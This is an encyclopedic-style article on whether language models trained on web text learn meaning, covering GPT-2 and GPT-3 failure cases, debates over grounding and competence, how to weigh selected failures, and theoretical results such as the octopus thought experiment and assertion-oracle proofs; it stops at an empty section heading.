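# Generalisation failures in language models trained on web text, and what they show about learning meaning

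## The argument that web text does not teach meaning

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely one piece of text is to follow another. The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and they get most of their abilities from text that their developers gather from the web. Such models have written fluent prose since about 2019, but researchers dispute whether they also learn what the prose means. Some linguists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists hold that web text teaches a model which words tend to go together but very little about what the words mean. As evidence, they cite the models' mistakes on questions that a child could answer. Their opponents reply that a program cannot predict text well without learning a good deal about what the text describes.

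Much of the modern dispute goes back to GPT-2, a model that OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The clearest early statement of the critics' case is *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay that the cognitive scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus published in the online magazine The Gradient in January 2020.

### Next-token prediction

Developers train a language model by giving it the beginning of a text and having it predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "I grew up in Athens and I speak fluent Greek." The model receives the words up to "fluent" and computes a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The right answer is "Greek" because that is the next word on the page, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the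 probability the model gave to the right token, which is about 0.5 for a probability of 0.6 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The model's loss is its average penalty on text outside the training set.

Guessing single tokens amounts to assigning a probability to whole documents. In the paper that introduced GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) start from the standard decomposition

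p(s₁ … sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁ … sₙ₋₁)

in which each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Writing works the same way. The model takes an opening text, called a prompt, draws a next token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats. Because of the draw, one prompt can have different continuations on different runs.

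Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on pages linked from Reddit, using only links that had earned at least three points from other users. The dataset contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, and the largest version of the model had 1.5 billion parameters. They did not train it for any particular task. They hypothesised that the web is full of accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as articles that quote a French sentence and then translate it, and that a large enough model would begin to learn translation because translating helps it predict such passages.

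GPT-2 was a base model, trained only to predict the next token. The chatbots of 2026 start out that way and then go through post-training, in which developers train them further with human examples, people's preferences between answers, or rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a sum is right. Reasoning models also learn in post-training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The difference affects how to interpret a model's mistakes, because post-training pushes a model towards answering the question, while a base model only continues the text, and the most likely continuation of a question on the web may be another question, a joke or a wrong answer.

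### Form and meaning

Form is the observable part of language, the marks, sounds or tokens, without what they are about. GPT-2's training data contained only form. Meaning is what an expression refers to, implies or is intended to convey, and these can differ. "Athens" refers to a city. "I put two trophies on a table and then add another" implies that three trophies are on the table. A speaker who remarks that it is cold in here may intend a request to shut the window. The psychologist Steven Pinker was concerned with intention when he responded to some of GPT-2's prose, which the journalist John Seabrook (2019) had sent him while reporting *The Next Word* for The New Yorker. Pinker objected that speakers begin with a meaning and a purpose and turn them into words, whereas a monologue that merely sounds like English lacks that starting point.

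Generalisation is correct performance on cases that differ from those in training. People generalise easily in language largely because of compositionality, the principle that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Anyone who understands "four plates" and "one cookie on each" can work out the number of cookies without having seen the phrases together before. Another article in The Gradient, *NLP's generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it*, describes a program that answered questions about pictures but lacked this ability. It often settled on an answer after processing half of the question, so the remaining words made no difference.

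### GPT-2 as a test of Locke

Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the old dispute between nativists and empiricists. Nativists, whom he traces from Plato and Kant to the linguist Noam Chomsky, hold that intelligence grows out of inborn equipment, such as a universal grammar or a basic grasp of objects, space and time. Empiricists, whose figurehead is the 17th-century philosopher John Locke, hold that experience and a general ability to learn are nearly enough. Marcus, a nativist, thought GPT-2 came close to being the learner that empiricists had imagined. Its designers built in no grammar, no list of nouns and verbs, no sentence trees and no notion of objects or causes, and then gave it 8 million times as much text as an influential group of neural-network researchers had used in the 1990s. He conceded that no learner is completely blank, because a network's architecture and learning rule are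 themselves a kind of starting equipment.

He also conceded that the model did much well. Its sentences were almost always grammatical and usually idiomatic. It kept to a topic and to the characters in the prompt, coped with typos and missing words, and often completed simple factual statements correctly, including one about the name for the moon blocking the sun. All of this came from one algorithm and a large body of text, with no hand-written rules about eclipses or animals. He found it astonishing that GPT-2, with no database linking places to languages, continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and likewise matched Rome with Italian and Shanghai with Mandarin.

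GPT-2 also failed at simple arithmetic, answering that two trophies plus another made five and that four plates with one cookie on each held 24 cookies. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had said such errors were peculiar to numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network on, so Marcus also wrote prompts without numbers. When one described someone leaving a set of keys in a pub and going home, GPT-2 placed the keys "in a little tower in England somewhere", according to the transcript in *My Bet*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander reran the prompts on a successor model in 2022 and got mostly better results.

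GPT-2 also failed at inference. The prompt "Every person in the town of Springfield loves Susan. Peter lives in Springfield. Therefore" should lead to the conclusion that Peter loves Susan. In one continuation, Peter had not known until that night that Susan was a ghost, and in another he did not love her at all. Given "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", GPT-2 produced the conclusion that A is bigger than B, which repeats a premise.

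Marcus also tested languages again, using places he presumed were rarer in the training text. In the model's answers, someone from Mykonos spoke fluent Creole, someone from Hamburg spoke English, and people from Cleveland and Trenton spoke Spanish. Only the answer for Figueres, in Spain, was what he expected. When he told the model that Delphi is in Greece and asked which language a man from there most likely speaks, three runs gave Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic".

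These cases are not equally strong. A person from Hamburg who writes in English has good reason to mention fluent English, and Alexander makes a similar point about Trenton, where few native speakers would boast of their English. Those continuations are reasonable guesses about how a web page continues, but the Creole of Mykonos and the 24 cookies are not.

A list of failures can also mislead, because a critic can choose which ones to include. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Danger* (2019), had warned against judging GPT-2 by demonstrations, since people who want to show off a system choose its successes and discard the rest. Marcus himself complained that The Economist had dropped four answers for each one it printed in an interview with GPT-2. The only overall figure in his essay is GPT-2's 20.6% accuracy on a pilot benchmark that he had presented in December 2019 at NeurIPS,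 a machine-learning conference. He gives neither the number of questions nor a human score for comparison.

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives two items from that benchmark. In one, someone has left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and GPT-2 gave their location as "at my mom's house". In the other, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. Marcus points out that the answers are of the right type, a place or a number, but wrong. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 acknowledges "world modeling failures" such as fires that burn under water. It also reports a better result on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can identify the noun a pronoun refers to. GPT-2 scored 70.7%, against 63.7% for the best earlier system and more than 92% for people.

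Marcus called GPT-2 "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis" and concluded that the experiment had so far failed despite having every advantage in the world. The claim about advantages was premature. Radford and colleagues had reported that even their largest model still underfit its training text, meaning that it had not yet captured all the regularity there, and that its predictions on unseen text were still improving with more training. Moreover, Locke meant by experience what comes through the senses and from the mind's reflection on its own workings, and web pages supply neither directly. The essay does establish the narrower point that a 2019 base model with 1.5 billion parameters could write fluent English and fail at one-step arithmetic and one-step logic. The systems of late 2026 are far larger, have gone through post-training and in many cases process images, so they need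 tests of their own.

### Prediction and interpretation

The opposing view in the essay is that of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. In a March 2019 lecture, he argued that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, that would be the equivalent of understanding. He later told Seabrook that he had used "understanding" informally and that nobody really knows what it means for a system to understand something. He said he had meant that a system that predicts well enough ought to understand, and that one that predicts less well will understand incompletely. Marcus quotes the sentence from the lecture without this later explanation.

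He answers that prediction is part of comprehension, but the core of comprehension is interpretation, which he describes as working out what has happened to whom and keeping track of it. People predict as they read, so they process "blue" faster after "the sky is". But they also understand sentences they did not expect. Shakespeare's first audience may not have expected him to compare someone to a summer's day, yet they understood him.

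Marcus and Sutskever were partly arguing about different claims. Marcus's example of Shakespeare's audience shows that understanding does not require perfect prediction, but it does not refute Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would be sufficient for understanding. The trophy example does not refute it either. The correct word after "the total number is" is "three", so a model that outputs "five" has failed at prediction as well as at addition, and Sutskever can say that its understanding was incomplete because its prediction was imperfect.

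Marcus's objection has more force against actual models, whose predictions are never perfect. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a penalty of about 10.8 on the trophy sentence. A model that had learned only that a small number comes next, and spread its probability evenly over ten of them, would have a penalty of about 2.3. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from learning the type of the answer. Learning to add removes the remaining penalty, but only in the small share of sentences that call for a sum. Next-token prediction does reward getting the content right, but the reward is small and comes late. The mistake about the frogs on the log is what one would expect from a model that had made the large early gains and little further progress.

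### Missing structure or missing grounding

Suppose that GPT-2 did fail to learn meaning. The critics disagree about the reason, and the disagreement has practical consequences, because the remedies differ.

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus attributes these failures to missing structure. He argues that a reliable system needs an internal model of the situation, with a record of which things exist, where they are and what has changed, and a way to update that record as the text goes on. His example is SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, which stored the positions of toy blocks, updated them after every move, and consulted them to answer questions. A system of this kind would record that the clothes were still at the dry cleaner's.

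Marcus illustrates the lack with a very small network trained to return whatever binary number it receives. Every number in its training set is even, so the last digit is always 0. The network then copies unseen even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it typically returns 1110. Each digit has its own connections, and training changes a connection in proportion to the signal that passes through it. Because the last digit is always 0 in training, its connections never change, and the network learns to output 0 for that digit whatever the input. A person sees a rule that applies to any digit and extends it. Marcus concludes that learning systems need operations over variables, which are rules of the form "for any x, return x", and he proposes hybrids that join neural networks to explicit knowledge and reasoning. The example explains his diagnosis but gives it less support in the case of GPT-2,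 whose design (the transformer) reuses the same connections at every position in a text and so avoids this particular problem.

Other researchers blame missing grounding, the lack of any link between words and the things or experiences they are about. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, trace the worry to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 compared a system that defines its symbols only through other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese, however big the dictionary is. A much-discussed thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on an undersea cable applies the same objection to language models. If this diagnosis is right, the problem is in the training data, and a better architecture trained on the same text would also fail.

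In a footnote to the Gradient essay, Marcus calls it absurd to excuse GPT-2 because it had text without images. He points out that readers grasp the famous six-word story offering a pair of unworn baby shoes for sale without a picture. But those readers have encountered babies and shoes, and they know about loss. The story shows that text can convey meaning to someone who already has grounding, but it leaves open whether text could supply meaning to a learner who starts with none. Marcus makes a better argument in *The Next Decade in AI*, where he notes that blind children learn language and build rich models of the world without sight. This is good evidence that images in particular are unnecessary. It is weaker evidence against the need for grounding in general, since a blind child touches, hears and moves about, and talks with people who are handling the same objects.

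The two diagnoses predict different results when a developer adds pictures to the training data. If structure is missing, pictures will not fix the errors. Marcus allowed that perceptual input might improve GPT-2, but he expected it to still lack internal models. If grounding is missing, a model that learns from both images and text should do better, and one that can also act and observe the results should do better still. Van Duijn and colleagues think that such systems weaken the premise of the octopus argument. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it has received some feedback from the world on the words "delete" and "file". They add that most of this feedback reaches the model as more text, and that it changes the model's parameters only if developers later train on it.

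The outcome of such a test also depends on which part of meaning it examines. Grounding mainly concerns reference, while the errors about trophies, frogs, keys and Peter of Springfield are all failures of inference. Adding one trophy to two does not require having seen a trophy. Pictures could therefore help a model learn what "trophy" refers to without improving its arithmetic, and each side could then cite a result in its favour. Both diagnoses predict that training a larger network of the same design on more text of the same kind should leave these errors largely in place. A text-only model that stopped making them on unfamiliar questions would be evidence against both explanations of GPT-2's mistakes.

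## What a failure can and cannot prove

Both diagnoses of GPT-2's mistakes begin with the same inference: the model answered a question wrongly, so it has no representation of what the question means. Meaning here is mostly what a description implies, such as how many frogs remain on a log. The inference needs at least four assumptions about the test:

- The prompt made clear what kind of answer the tester wanted.
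- The division of the text into tokens kept everything the question depended on.
- The sampled answer was typical of the model's answers.
- The task required only the capacity that the tester wanted to measure.

If one of these is false, a model that does represent the meaning can still answer wrongly.

### Prompts, tokens and samples

In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticised GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2, in the MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator*. One of their prompts describes a thirsty person with a bad cold who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, cannot smell it, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The mixture is harmless, but the prompt contains no question about that. GPT-3 is a base model, which only continues text, and the prompt reads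 like the start of a story in which something is about to go wrong. When Marcus and Davis presented the same passage as a question about dangerous mixtures, with two options, GPT-3 chose the safe one.

They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, and that GPT-3 barely understands what words mean. The unpredictability is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but it doesn't show a lack of understanding, because a model may represent a fact and use it unreliably. The correct answer also proves little, since guessing between two options would have been right half the time.

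Tokens can cause a different sort of failure. Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", a word that a model may receive as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) therefore likens the mistake to a limit of perception. Researchers disagree about how much tokens explain. *Say Anything but This* (2026) reports more than 11,000 trials on ten open models and traces some of their reasoning failures to the fact that different token sequences can encode the same text. *CharBench* (2025) reports that accuracy in counting letters depends more on how often the letter occurs than on how the word is split. *SyntaxBench* (2026) recommends separating results by tokenisation in any test of this kind, so that failures caused by the tokeniser are not attributed to the model. Spelling belongs to form, so a model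 that miscounts the r's may still have learned that strawberries are fruit.

Chance affects the answer too. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) include a prompt about a child whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo when the child was born. GPT-3 placed the birth in Barcelona when set to always return the most probable continuation, but in Tokyo when set to allow some randomness. Grading also adds noise. Marcus and Davis marked the first answer a success, although it goes on to say that the child has never been to Barcelona.

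Repeating a prompt controls for chance but not for wording. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model gave that answer in all 20 runs when a reasoning template was the only added instruction. When the same template was placed inside each of two longer sets of instructions, the model gave it in 6 of 20 runs with one set and in none with the other. A tester who used only one of these versions could have concluded after 20 runs that the model always understood the situation, or that it never did.

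### Competence and performance

The assumption that a task measures a single capacity is the hardest to check. Linguists have had terms for this problem since Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), which called a speaker's knowledge of a language competence and the actual use of the language performance. Limited memory, distraction and slips all affect performance, so it reflects competence imperfectly. One of Chomsky's examples contains the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The phrase is grammatical, but most readers struggle to follow it. Chomsky attributes the difficulty to memory, and a reader with a pencil can work out who recognised whom.

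Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, mainly neural networks that classify images, using a method from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists avoided this problem by showing babies puppet shows, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. Avoiding a physical limitation can also confirm that a capacity is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its syntax, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

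Firestone recommends the same approach with machines. A tester can give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or choose for each the version of the task that suits it. In one experiment, people labelled meaningless-looking patterns using only the labels available to an image classifier, and they agreed with its apparently absurd choices more often than chance would predict. But nine image networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, although they easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching. Neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain why they did worse than people on the first task.

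Millière and Rathkopf (2024) extend the argument to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a model "knows" anything. They describe three kinds of factor that can hide competence.

A model may fail a test because the task demands more than the ability being tested. To test a model's sensitivity to grammar, a tester can ask it which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gave better results, since the question also requires an explicit judgement about grammar. Unequal preparation can also make models look less able than people. Lakretz and colleagues found that people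 outdid language models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. A reasoning model that fails a problem when limited to a few intermediate steps may solve it when allowed more. One learned mechanism may also interfere with another. For example, a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, can contain a general method for adding but still get new sums wrong because memorised sums interfere with its answers.

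If a defender can excuse every mistake by pointing to some hidden obstacle, the claim of competence no longer predicts anything. For example, Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. Webb and colleagues answered that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run code. The strength of that defence depends on whether counting is separate from analogy or part of it, and people must also keep track of the steps. A tester can check the defence by giving the model a reliable way to count. If the model still fails, poor counting doesn't explain its mistakes.

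### Old models as evidence about new ones

Even a fair test measures only the model tested. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) defines underclaiming as making the best current systems seem less capable than they are. Its main example is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who automatically altered the passages in a reading test in ways that fooled many systems but not people. The strongest system they tested scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on one altered version. By 2019 a newer system, XLNet, scored 89 and 69, cutting the error rate on the altered version by about half. Papers kept citing the 2017 result as a description of "current" systems.

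Bowman also checked ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed trained language models. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and the median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. This matters because similar models can perform very differently. BERT, from 2018, scored slightly below chance on one version of the Winograd pronoun test, while its successor DeBERTa, which has a nearly identical design, scored 96%.

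He accepts that good analysis takes time and does not deny that companies and the press exaggerate successes. He says anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He asks less of those who report successes because developers usually preserve successes in the next generation of models but try to fix failures.

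### The weight of one failure

Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should change someone's mind. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a model relying on surface patterns fails a certain kind of prompt 60% of the time, and a model with a sound but noisy grasp fails it 10% of the time. If a tester chooses one prompt in advance and the model fails, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Someone who began with even odds should now think it about 86% likely that the model relies on surface patterns.

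Now suppose the tester tries 20 prompts and reports only that some of them failed. A model relying on surface patterns is almost certain to fail at least once, but a sound model will probably do so too:

(1 − 0.4²⁰) / (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.14

A 50% probability now rises to only about 53%. The failures the tester prints may look as absurd as before, but the report provides almost no information, because either model would very probably have produced a similar one.

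A full count of failures would have been far more useful. Twelve failures in 20 prompts would favour the surface-pattern hypothesis by about 3.3 million to 1, and two failures would favour the sound-grasp hypothesis by about 60,000 to 1. These figures assume the prompts are independent, so 20 near-copies of one prompt would provide much weaker evidence.

The 60% and 10% are invented, but the calculation shows that the assumptions about prompts, tokens and samples matter because each keeps the sound model's failure rate low. If a question depends on letters that tokenisation obscures, for example, even a sound model might fail half the time, and the ratio for a single failure would fall from 6 to 1.2.

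The GPT-3 tests were selected in a similar way, as Marcus and Davis acknowledged. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the 157 tests for them. Marcus and Davis had designed the prompts to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game continued reasonably and kept no record of those prompts. They graded the remaining tests as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". The 157 tests were also not independent, since *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports only about 80 distinct examples, almost all of them run at two settings.

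Nobody can work out GPT-3's failure rate from these figures. The filter removed prompts that a closely related model could handle, which probably raised the share of failures by an unknown amount. In the extreme case Bowman describes, a test made up entirely of one model's errors gives that model a score of zero, however capable it is. The GPT-3 tests do show that the model sometimes produced absurd continuations of simple stories, which is enough to refute the claim that it was reliable. The magazine article concluded that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more". Seventy failures chosen in this way cannot support so general a claim. The 71 successes do not refute it either, because correlations between words can also produce correct answers.

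### Right answers without understanding

Successes need the same scrutiny as failures. Training data may contain test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. If a model was trained on web text that included a question and its answer, a correct response may be recall. Contamination is especially likely for published failures. Marcus's prompts have been on the web since January 2020, so a later model's correct answer about the two trophies is weaker evidence than a correct answer to a new question of the same kind.

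A shortcut is a cue that happens to go with the right answer in a particular test. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) cites a study by Chung and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 scored higher on two tests of logical reasoning when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning. The scores therefore did not measure logic alone.

In an invented example, a model with a sound grasp of meaning passes a new prompt 90% of the time and a model that relies on surface patterns passes 40% of the time, so one pass favours the sound grasp by 2.25 to 1. If the surface-pattern model has memorised the question and passes 95% of the time, the ratio drops to about 0.95 to 1, and a pass barely distinguishes the two.

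Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a correct answer merely because the model reached it in a way a person wouldn't. A general method for adding is competence even if no person would add that way, but a table of memorised sums is not, because it fails on any sum it doesn't contain. To tell the two apart, a tester has to check whether the model generalises to new cases.

### What makes a failure informative

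Jiang and Zhai's experiment is a more informative test. A computer program writes puzzles about a line of 4 to 1,024 named people. Each puzzle gives the order of every neighbouring pair ("Amy is in front of Bob"), in shuffled sequence, and the model must say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Each puzzle has a twin with the same answer, in which some statements are reversed ("Bob is behind Amy") and the statements come in a different order. There are 200 pairs of puzzles at each length, and half the correct answers are "yes". Because the program follows a fixed rule, a tester cannot keep only the puzzles that a model gets wrong.

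The twins act as matched controls. On the puzzles with 1,024 names, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly, but it got both twins right in only 56.8% of the pairs. In almost a third of the pairs it got one right and the other wrong, although both had the same underlying order. When the puzzles used "left" and "right" instead of "front" and "behind", its accuracy on the original versions, averaged over all lengths, fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" 78% of the time. A handful of chosen examples would not reveal this bias.

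The experiment also shows that a model can fail from a lack of computation rather than a lack of ability. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, scored 77.1% on the original puzzles when it answered at once and 99.9% when it reasoned at length. But on a separate set with 2,048 names, it scored 94.0% on the original puzzles and 65.0% on their twins, even with long reasoning. Jiang and Zhai caution that this set also differed in presentation, so length alone may not explain the drop.

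Their use of "competence" is stricter than Chomsky's. They require correct answers across the whole family of puzzles, so a single error counts against a model, and they add that no finite number of successes can certify competence. By that standard, a person who lost their place among 2,047 shuffled statements would lack the competence to put things in order. A model can also answer correctly without following the chain. The person at the front is never behind anyone, so a single statement about that person can be enough to identify them.

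A human baseline guards against holding machines to a standard that people do not meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term anthropofabulation for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies it to critics of neural networks. The people tested need the same questions as the model, comparable instructions and a similar amount of time or paper, or the comparison will repeat the problem Lampinen found.

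Testing newer models matters for the reason Bowman gave, and a program that writes new puzzles makes it easy. If a failure disappears in the next generation, it was a limit of one model. But if several generations fail on new questions that people answer easily, even after testers have removed the likely obstacles, the failure is evidence about how all of those models learn.

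## Theory: what can be learned from text in principle

Some researchers have studied in theory what a perfect learner could acquire from unlimited text and computing power. If even that learner had to miss some part of meaning, no model trained on text alone could acquire that part, and developers would need other data to teach it. Otherwise, the mistakes of real models would have to come from their size, their design or the way developers train them.

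Some researchers think almost no meaning can be learned from text, while others think a good deal can. They disagree partly because they focus on different parts of meaning, such as what a speaker intends, what a word refers to or what a sentence implies.

### The octopus and the Java programs

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known negative answer. The two computational linguists (NLU stands for natural language understanding) define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

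M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things speakers may want to convey, and M is the set of pairs in which speakers can use the expression to convey the intent. "Open the window!" pairs with the wish that the listener open a particular window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. Bender and Koller also recognise standing meaning, which stays the same every time someone uses an expression, but they require that it too connect to something outside language, so that a person could check a sentence against the world. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn which intents or standing meanings go with them.

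Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, because such messages have a mainly social purpose and need only be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or rope are, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said after similar messages. A accepts the reply because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and the octopus cannot help. GPT-2 continued much the same plea with "You're not going to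 get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried it, so it gave no useful advice either.

It is hard to deny that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, since it has never had any contact with coconuts or with anyone pointing at them. The story gives weaker support to the prediction that its messages would sooner or later give it away, because that depends on what text has passed through the cable. If A and B had spent years telegraphing survival manuals to each other, the octopus would have seen many sentences connecting bears, sticks and sharp points, and it might have sent back usable advice without knowing what a bear looks like.

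Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference. People keep forming new intents about a changing world, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is a good argument against a learner that memorises, but a learner that worked out general rules would not need to store the pairs. The dispute is about whether text allows a learner to work out those rules.

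The question is clearer for programming languages, because a program's meaning is the output it returns for each input. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They admit that this seems unfair, but say that is the point, because the training data never contained what the test requires.

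GitHub does contain some examples of inputs and outputs, because programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code returns the right result. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests. They add that its developers would have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests, and they count this as partial grounding rather than learning from form.

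Bender and Koller also limit the argument to systems trained only to predict text. They exempt models trained on data that labels how two passages are related in meaning, and they expect pictures and records of successful conversations to help. The argument therefore applies to base models, but not directly to the chatbots of late 2026, which have also gone through post-training. Even for base models, they allow that prediction teaches an incomplete reflection of meaning that is useful in practice, which leaves open how incomplete it must be.

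### Learning from assertions

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalise the exchange about unit tests. They consider one part of meaning, the value of an expression, as 8 is the value of 2+6. They ask whether a machine could learn which expressions have the same value if it had much better hints than any real text provides.

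The hints come from an assertion oracle, an imaginary source that the learner can ask whether two expressions, e and e′, have the same value in a given context. The context is the text to the left and right of the place where the expressions would stand. The oracle returns 1 if the values are the same and 0 if they are not. In real code, a line such as "assert x == 3" gives the same sort of hint, because programmers normally write checks that they expect to pass. An English sentence like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" gives a similar one, since people tend to say what they believe. But a corpus contains only the assertions that somebody happened to write, whereas the oracle answers any such question and never errs.

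Merrill and colleagues call success "emulation", and it involves two machines. The first turns each expression into a representation and can consult the oracle while doing so. The second takes two representations and a context and decides, without the oracle, whether the expressions have the same value in that context. A class of languages can be emulated if a single pair of machines always gives the right answer for every language in the class.

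Their positive result covers strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Sums of whole numbers behave this way, because 2+6 is 8 whether or not someone writes +4 after it. The proof gives a procedure:

1. List all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first.
2. Go down the list and ask the oracle whether each string has the same value as the target expression, with no surrounding text.
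3. Stop at the first match and return its position in the list.

The procedure always stops, because the list includes the target, which matches itself. The first match for both 2+2 and 1+3 is 4, so the procedure represents both by the position of 4 in the list. The second machine then only has to check whether two positions are equal. Since context never changes a value in these languages, the answer is correct in every context. Merrill and colleagues extend the result from equality to other relations of meaning.

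Such a learner has sorted expressions into groups with equal values, but it has not learned that 4 is the number of legs on a dog. Merrill and colleagues agree that a system without grounding does not learn reference in this direct sense. But at least for languages this simple, their theorem contradicts the stronger claim that such a system cannot even imitate understanding.

The negative result concerns languages in which an expression can change its value with the context, as variables do in code and pronouns do in English. Consider a family of languages based on the programming language Python, in which every program looks like this:

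```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

The number n appears in the program and varies between programs. M is a hidden value, either a whole number or infinity, that is fixed for the whole language. Other programs are the same except that they print True instead of leq(). To emulate the language, the machines must determine for every n whether leq() equals True, which happens exactly when n is less than M.

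Suppose that M is infinite. The learner asks the oracle about a finite number of programs, the largest of which contains the number n_q, and the oracle answers "same" every time. An adversary then switches to a language in which M = n_q + 1. Every number the learner asked about is still below M, so the oracle gives the same answers and the learner builds the same representations. But the next program has different values in the two languages. If n_q is 1,000, then 1,001 < M is true when M is infinite and false when M is 1,001. The machine that compares representations receives the same ones in both cases and must give the same answer, so it is wrong about one of the languages. No finite number of questions removes the problem, because the adversary can always choose M after seeing how far the learner got.

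The proof is correct, but it relies on a very strict standard. The learner must emulate without any mistakes and handle arbitrarily large numbers. If n could not exceed a million, the learner could find M in about 20 questions by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time. Merrill and colleagues mention this shortcut. They also note that a person may have a competence and still make errors of performance, which their definition rules out, and they leave a probabilistic version for later work.

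A person who ran a thousand of these programs and watched the results would face the same difficulty as a learner given only text, because their finite list of outcomes would also fit both languages. Being told M, which Merrill and colleagues compare to a cryptographic key, helps. The counterexample is therefore closer to the general problem of inferring a rule from finitely many cases than to the octopus's problem of never having seen a coconut.

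Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages. They sketch an English counterpart in which a text mentions an unspecified number and then says that some other number is less than it. They expect English to be harder than code because the meaning of words like "that" also depends on things outside the text. This is reasonable, but English speakers seldom need to distinguish a hidden infinite number from a very large one, and they understand one another without being right every time.

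### What a single utterance leaves open

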